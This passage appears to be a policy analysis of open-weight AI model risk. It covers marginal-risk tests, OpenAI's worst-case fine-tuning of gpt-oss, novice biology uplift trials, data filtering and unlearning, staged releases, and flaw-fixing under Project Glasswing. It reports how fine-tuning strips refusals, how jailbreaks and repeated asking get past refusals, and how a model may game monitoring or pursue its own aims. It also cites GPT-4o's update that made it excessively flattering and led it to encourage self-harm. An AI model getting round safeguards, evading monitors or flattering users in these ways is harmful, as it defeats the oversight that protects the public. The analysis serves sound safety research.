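People who use the marginal test accept the problem. OpenAI's researchers, whose study of gpt-oss is the most careful application of the test so far, warned that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any single clear jump. They recommended considering absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend has changed what is safe to publish. In practice, this means comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a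 certain date, or setting a ceiling that no model may exceed, however many similar ones already exist.

A ceiling is hard for a single company to justify. If the other four developers in the table will publish their weights anyway, the fifth prevents less than a quarter of the added harm by withholding its own. Marginal risk therefore reasonably measures what one developer's decision changes, but it is a poor guide for a government or an industry agreement that can influence all five.

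### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a new model refuses harmful requests. A refusal rate measures how the model behaves as released, but an attacker will modify the model.

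OpenAI's staff played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a model like the larger of the two gpt-oss models from scratch. They first removed that model's trained-in safeguards, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. Removing safeguards this way is cheap for most open-weight models, and the next section discusses whether anyone can make them last. The staff then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

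In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

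The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI trained the model on 264 security puzzles in which a player must break into a deliberately flawed system, but the training barely helped. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. Every model tested, including o3, scored zero on five simulated networks unless the testers gave hints.

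OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. It therefore considered the model's absolute risk as well as the marginal risk of releasing it.

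The study's weaknesses could bias its results in both directions. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But its training data were limited and its tools simple, and a real attacker with better data and tools might have made the model more capable of harm. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model. Still, the method is much more informative than a refusal rate, and few other developers have published anything comparable.

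The result quickly became outdated. Wallace and colleagues predicted that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and a year later Kimi K3 could complete a simulated network attack. Developers still use refusal rates as headline figures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. It also covers tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which are more useful for estimating what someone could do with an altered copy.

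### Do models help novices with biology?

A model's test scores don't show whether a person with no training could use it to make something dangerous, so researchers give one group AI and another only the internet, and compare how well they do. The difference is usually called uplift.

Two trials in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants, and the policy institute RAND compared attack plans from teams with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which collects trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports better results for later models, with uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

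In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer hard biology questions or write code for biological problems, working entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

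The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help.

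Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through most of the individual steps. But the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial says the result surprised many experts.

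Only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect even a large effect. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They present the result as a finding about the models tested, which date from mid-2025. The biosecurity review reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. That shows the advice has improved, but it doesn't show whether a novice could follow it.

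Both trials used mainly closed models, but their results are still relevant to open weights. Hong and colleagues had the screening of biology questions switched off, so their participants were using something close to what an open-weight model offers some months later. The trials measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet. Neither compared an open-weight model with a closed one that had its safeguards on, so they don't show how much a release adds to the AI people already have. Neither trial gave AI to experienced biologists, who may be able to do more with a good answer.

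Even when uplift is measured well, the extra harm depends on how likely a catastrophe was without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of someone causing an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 40 expected deaths a year. If the original chance was 1 in 1,000, the same uplift adds 4,000. No trial can measure the original chance, so how much an uplift of 1.4 worries someone depends largely on their own estimate of that chance.

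### Refusals and recorded misuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, tested how GLM-5.2 responds to dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities, and that it refused none of the tasks in either field. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

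How much GLM-5.2 added depends on the comparison. It added little to what closed models could already do, but a lot to what Opus 4.7 would agree to do for a stranger. However, a refusal doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Many of SaferAI's biology tasks and much hacking work have legitimate uses, so a model that refuses nearly everything also turns away defenders.

Recorded misuse is clearest for images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The offenders depend on being able to modify the model and run it without being monitored. This direct evidence of harm is the strongest case against publishing a particular kind of model without precautions.

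For text models, the evidence is mostly of tools that could be misused, with few confirmed crimes. People have published thousands of versions with the safeguards disabled, and researchers have found versions built specifically for malicious tasks. Their existence doesn't establish how many people used them to hurt anyone, or whether those people would have failed without them. Some people may want an uncensored model for fiction or security research.

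### Why the danger line is lower for open weights

Many AI companies set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection. Tse and colleagues argue that these thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They base this on a framework with four dimensions.

The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what controls. A closed model runs mostly through the developer's own channels, while an open-weight model may run in a hospital, a bank or a home, under different laws and with varying oversight or none.

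The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Publishing the weights gives all of them access to the model at once, and the better-equipped groups can pass altered copies to the rest.

Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Assessors can test a closed model as the company runs it, with its filters and refusals in place. For an open-weight model, they need to find out the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do after fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

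The fourth dimension, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Resilience improves, for example, when software makers fix flaws quickly or companies that sell DNA check what customers order. Open models can help because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems. Papadatos thinks people overstate this benefit, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

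A release is too risky when the first three dimensions together create more risk than resilience can absorb. Open-weight models reach that point sooner, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose society can tolerate 10 successful attacks a year from a model, and a closed service blocks 80% of the attacks its model could otherwise carry out. The closed model reaches the limit when it could carry out 50 attacks a year without that blocking. An open-weight model has no service to block attacks, so it reaches the limit at 10. If fine-tuning also makes it 25% more effective, it reaches the limit when the released version could carry out only 8.

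The gap depends almost entirely on how much the closed service blocks. If it blocked 20% instead of 80%, the closed model would reach its limit at 12.5 attacks, hardly more than the open one. Tse and colleagues concede that the higher threshold for closed models assumes their developers govern themselves effectively. They also concede that customers have sometimes undone safeguards through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell.

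The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and it has developers judge the four dimensions together instead of scoring each one. This gives a company that wants to publish a lot of room to justify doing so. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 when it released that model in June. But including resilience has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because a model that is too dangerous to publish in January can become acceptable by July if defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

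### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave the much-discussed danger of loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights make worse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

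There are good reasons for this position. The most capable models are closed, so a system able to evade its developers would probably appear first inside a closed lab. Open weights also let outsiders study how a model works, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

The opposing argument is that a developer cannot recall released weights after someone discovers a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a widely copied model turned out to pursue aims of its own, nobody could switch off every copy. According to the framework itself, ordinary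 fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and flaws in a popular model, including an ability to game monitoring, spread to everything built on it. Those are some of the conditions under which people would expect to lose control.

Tse and colleagues are right that evidence is lacking, but it would be hard to get. A closed developer can search its logs for signs that a model is resisting instructions, whereas nobody has logs for all the copies of an open-weight model. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason for confidence, particularly about future models that can act for long periods without supervision.

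### People misuse closed models too

Defenders of open weights often reply, with some justification, that criminals use closed models as well. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fair comparison has to include closed models' failures, which a later section covers.

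Still, the reply only narrows the difference. A closed developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of one, and some closed models refuse much more than others. To show that open release adds no harm, its defenders would need evidence that people who misuse open models could do the same things with closed ones, at about the same cost and with about the same chance of being caught.

Counting reported cases won't settle how much extra harm releasing weights makes possible, because the count would make closed models look worse than they are. Closed developers can see misuse on their own services, and some publish reports about it, while misuse of a downloaded model usually leaves no record. Casper and colleagues describe how hard it is even to find out where open models have spread and what people do with them.

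Researchers could get better evidence from a trial that gives people the same harmless stand-in tasks and randomly assigns each person one of three sets of tools: the internet alone, a closed model with its public safeguards, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The difference in performance between the last two groups would measure what open weights add for that kind of task. The researchers would need to record the time and money each group spent, because a safeguard that delays someone for a month has some value even if it eventually fails. They would also need to repeat the trial every few months.

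Better incident records would help answer the questions that a trial can't. Police and security teams could note which model an attacker used whenever they recover the attacker's machine, and defenders could report attacks they used open models to stop. The most useful records may be those that show what people do after a closed developer bans them for misuse. Open weights are adding little harm if most banned users open another account with a closed service. But if they move to an open-weight model and carry on, the harm they do from then on is what the marginal risk test is meant to measure.

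## Can a capable model be made safe to release openly?

No known method makes a published model safe against someone with the money, data and skill to retrain it. The existing methods make misuse harder, and a cautious release procedure gives defenders some time before the weights come out. Keeping knowledge out of a model works better against biological misuse than against hacking, and the reverse is true of delaying release.

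### What survives release

A closed service combines protections that run on the developer's servers with protections inside the model itself. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model gets only the protections inside the model.

| Protection | In a closed service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, identity checks and account bans | The developer runs them | Gone |
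| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Repair or withdrawal of a faulty model | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
| Refusals learned in training | Work alongside the filters | Remain until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Knowledge suppressed after training | Hard for customers to reach | Fine-tuning often brings it back |
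| Knowledge the model never learned | Missing | Missing until someone supplies it |

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate guard models that screen requests and answers, for people who want to run their own filters. Anyone can switch these guard models off, but Tse and colleagues still recommend them for preventing accidents and deterring unskilled abusers.

Refusals are only slightly harder to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo them. Some models also refuse little to begin with. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as released, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working exploits. A developer that wants lasting protection therefore has to change what the weights contain.

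### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable method so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. The strictest version discarded the rest. A lighter version used a small classifier model in the last phase of training to recheck the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

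The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 weight adjustments during fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

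Filtering training data lasts longer as a safeguard because an attacker has to teach the model the subject for the first time, which takes more computing and, above all, suitable text. A model that learned the subject and was then trained to withhold it still has most of the knowledge in its weights, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

Other groups have found smaller or larger effects, depending on the subject and the method. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data, which cut its lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filter had little effect on gpt-oss, and that developers disclose too little about their filters to show why some succeed.

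Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging for their use at the frontier.

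Data filtering can be cheap to reverse, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation changes a viral protein. Filtering reduced this gain from size to 36% of its usual level and barely affected the gain on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost ability, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even 100 times that amount would be only about $8,000.

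Maiwald and colleagues made the same calculation for *Deep Ignorance*. One attack took close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. That figure assumes the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection a filter gives therefore depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to collect. Public databases contain the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues removed, but practical laboratory knowledge is scattered across many papers, and collecting it requires knowing which papers matter.

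### What a filter cannot stop

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a question about each of 1,000 summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. Someone running a model at home can therefore supply much of what the filter removed by attaching a search tool or a folder of papers.

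A person who can find the right paper can read it without a model, but this is less reassuring if the model is better at finding the paper. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test comparing large models with and without knowledge of a subject when both can search. Such a test would show how much of a filter's benefit remains in ordinary use.

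Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Thinking Machines, the American company Mira Murati founded, argues similarly in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents. The company concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what a filter removed.

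Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work, because finding and exploiting flaws takes largely the same skills as good programming. All of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, and Z.AI writes in the model card that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but had not aimed for such a large improvement in exploiting them. The model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Filtering the original training text would probably have done little to prevent this, since the model improved through practice.

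### Changing a model that already knows

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, an approach called unlearning. One version, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model to disrupt its usual internal activity on dangerous subjects while preserving it on others. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary questions. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using an answer supplied in the prompt.

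Circuit breaking is weak because it leaves the knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Tse and colleagues report that other unlearning methods fail similarly, some after fine-tuning on a handful of harmless examples.

O'Brien and colleagues got the best results by combining data filtering with circuit breaking, but none of their models withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt. Teaching a model false biology gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on questions about real biology.

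One common form of tamper-resistant training repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, even the best failed after several hundred fine-tuning steps. Each defence had been trained against only a narrow range of attacks. The models that resisted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

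The gap between several hundred steps and 10,000 matters less to an attacker than to a researcher because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

A newer approach is to control where a model stores dangerous knowledge as it trains. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds separate modules to a model and steers what it learns about each sensitive subject into one of them. Switching off a module leaves a model close to one trained on data with that subject filtered out. From a single training run, a developer could keep the complete model for approved customers and publish a version without the sensitive modules. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the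 method in Claude and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Green, yellow and red

Since no safeguard is certain to last, the decision to publish depends on how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some means of hearing about problems afterwards.
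- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take further precautions. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by offering the model through an API while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a defined limit for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again.

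The yellow zone is the difficult case, because most of the precautions that make a closed model tolerable there stop working once its weights are published. Before publishing them, the developer needs a reason to believe that the model now belongs in the green zone, either because its abilities turned out to be weaker than feared or because society has become better defended. The framework leaves that judgement to the developer and gives no numerical test for it.

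If a model turns red after release, the framework's only remedy is action by others, such as hosting sites and the people defending likely targets. Under the framework, developers should also set lower danger thresholds for open weights, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, applied something like the yellow zone to GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported. Vetted security partners got the model first, then API customers, and the weights came last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

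During the staged period, Z.AI limited the most sensitive exploit features to its partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. It also gave defenders useful information by opening a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. But Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, so the new refusals would protect only against people who left them in place.

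Two weeks is also a short time for repairing software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can exploit 1,000 flaws, and that defenders with early access fix half of the remaining ones every eight weeks. About 840 flaws would still be open after two weeks, and 125 after 24 weeks. The true rate is much higher for a web browser that updates itself than for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years.

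Announcing the length of the delay in advance also leads customers and competitors to expect the weights on a certain date, so a company that finds a problem in the second week is under pressure to publish anyway. Even so, Z.AI's staged release was more cautious than most open developers' releases. A stronger version would state beforehand which test results would extend the delay.

### The argument for waiting longer

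Thinking Machines proposes tying each stage of a release to evidence instead of a date. The company's rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage. Its central idea, which Tse and colleagues share, is that the safety of a release depends on both the model and the world it enters.

Different groups would get different kinds of access before the weights came out. Defenders could query the model early to find and fix weaknesses, much as software makers get private notice of a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model into better security tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The general public would use a monitored version, so the developer could see how people try to misuse the model and respond before releasing the weights.

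Under this plan, the developer would keep the weights private if the monitored version revealed serious misuse or if defences had not improved. Thinking Machines admits it has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. It also has a commercial interest in the plan, since it sells Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as a middle stage.

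Thinking Machines' first release skipped the public part of this sequence. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights of its model Inkling were available at launch, while those of the smaller Inkling-Small would follow after testing. The company defends the decision by arguing that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests and found it no more dangerous than comparable open models. This was a reasonable case for a model behind the frontier, but it relies on comparison with existing open models, which allows risk to build up over many releases.

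Delaying a model's release works best when the danger shrinks with time. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Defenses against a new virus, such as better vaccines or tighter checks on DNA orders, may take years to put in place. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay of a few months therefore mainly postpones the risk.

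The benefit also depends on how well the developer guards the model in the meantime. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the Thinking Machines proposal but also lists an essay in which Florian Brand argues that people regularly get past the guardrails of closed models. If the hosted version is easy to abuse, waiting protects fewer people, though the developer can still see some of the abuse and close accounts. If another developer publishes an equally capable model first, most of the remaining benefit disappears.

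As a compromise between open and closed release, a developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model without its cooperation. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and that sending data back and forth for every word slows the model down. A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

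### Who would pay?

Casper and colleagues conclude that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models. Such safeguards mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers, and few customers would pay extra for a model that knows less about pathogens. The work may also fail, since enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard.

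Competition makes the problem worse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a barely tested model that another would consider too dangerous. A developer that pays for careful filtering cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

Developers' own reports suggest they did little in 2025 to make open-weight models safe to release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded open-weight language models, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by altering the model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have taken precautions without describing them. Z.AI's staged release and Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling show that practice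 has since improved at two companies.

Much of the research has come from elsewhere. EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute produced *Deep Ignorance*, using some donated chips. The institute also worked on the protein study with Oxford and others. Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, contributed to several of the remaining projects. It has a reason to help, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model lacks.

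Finding out whether a filter works on a large model costs much more than running the filter. Developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter failed, and then have to start again. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the number in GLM-5.3. To measure the effect at GLM-5.3's scale, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter, and then pay experts to attack both. Only a leading developer or a government could afford this. Public money is the more natural source because every open developer could use the result, though companies could perhaps contribute computing and access to their training data.

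## Does keeping the strongest models closed protect the public?

Keeping a model closed stops some people who would misuse it and slows others. It offers less protection against thieves and rival developers, and almost none against harm the model itself causes inside the company that built it. The overall effect is hard to measure because most of the evidence comes from the developers.

### Controls on the developer's server

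If a customer asks a closed model for help breaking into a company's payroll system and the filters miss the request, an investigator can later link it to other requests from the same account and close the account. The developer can then adjust the filters so the same trick fails for the next customer or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A company hosting the model could have noticed an account that kept asking.

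Developers use these controls. According to its *Security* page, Anthropic published case studies in September 2026 of malicious operations that its threat intelligence team had disrupted over the previous eight months. But case studies can't show how often the controls work. If a developer shuts down 50 criminal operations, those may be nearly all the operations using its models or one in a hundred. The developer could find out how often it catches them by hiring testers to pose as criminals without telling its monitoring staff. It could then publish how many testers the staff caught and how long it took.

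The filters sometimes fail, as FAR.AI's jailbreaks and the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues showed. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) conceded that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this as its reason for not releasing the model to the public. Keeping the weights private wasn't enough, so the company also limited who could use the model.

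### Defenders first

When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it wrote that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software or defend large networks, such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. This gave them a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

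The project began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged the project with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access.

Some security specialists suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

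The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and the same amount of searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

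Epoch's review supports restricting the model because of its skill at building exploits, but also suggests that defenders could do much of the searching for flaws with models anyone can buy. In May, Anthropic's customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How many flaws did people fix?

Companies that controlled their own code moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

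Open-source projects had a harder time, since many depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security specialists checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and that they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

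Later counts vary widely. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes. In November, the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure of 629.

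| Count in 2026 | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 7 June | 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% |
| VulnCheck, ledger of 2 November | 37,966 findings | 217 | 0.6% |
| EconoTimes, 30 November | 5,087 flaws in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

These shares don't form a trend, because each count starts from a different total. VulnCheck's share looks especially low because it is calculated from every finding in the ledger, of which only 7,349 were public. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's own dashboard and concluded that part of it was fair and part rested on a misreading. It also notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly made in their own products. Some open-source fixes are missing too,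 since some maintainers correct flaws without announcing it. The jump from 217 to 629 in a month may therefore reflect a different way of counting more than an increase in repairs.

Even the higher figure leaves most of the reported open-source flaws unfixed. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and even wrong reports take time to check. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many were fixed.

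Firefox benefited from the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, but a volunteer project with a pile of unread reports has lost much of that head start. More access to closed models would do little for such a project without money or people to write the fixes. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws instead of the customary 90 days. This will press maintainers to work faster and may expose the users of those who can't.

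VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, criminals may have had easier ways in, or other attacks may have gone unnoticed.

### Who gains more from wider access?

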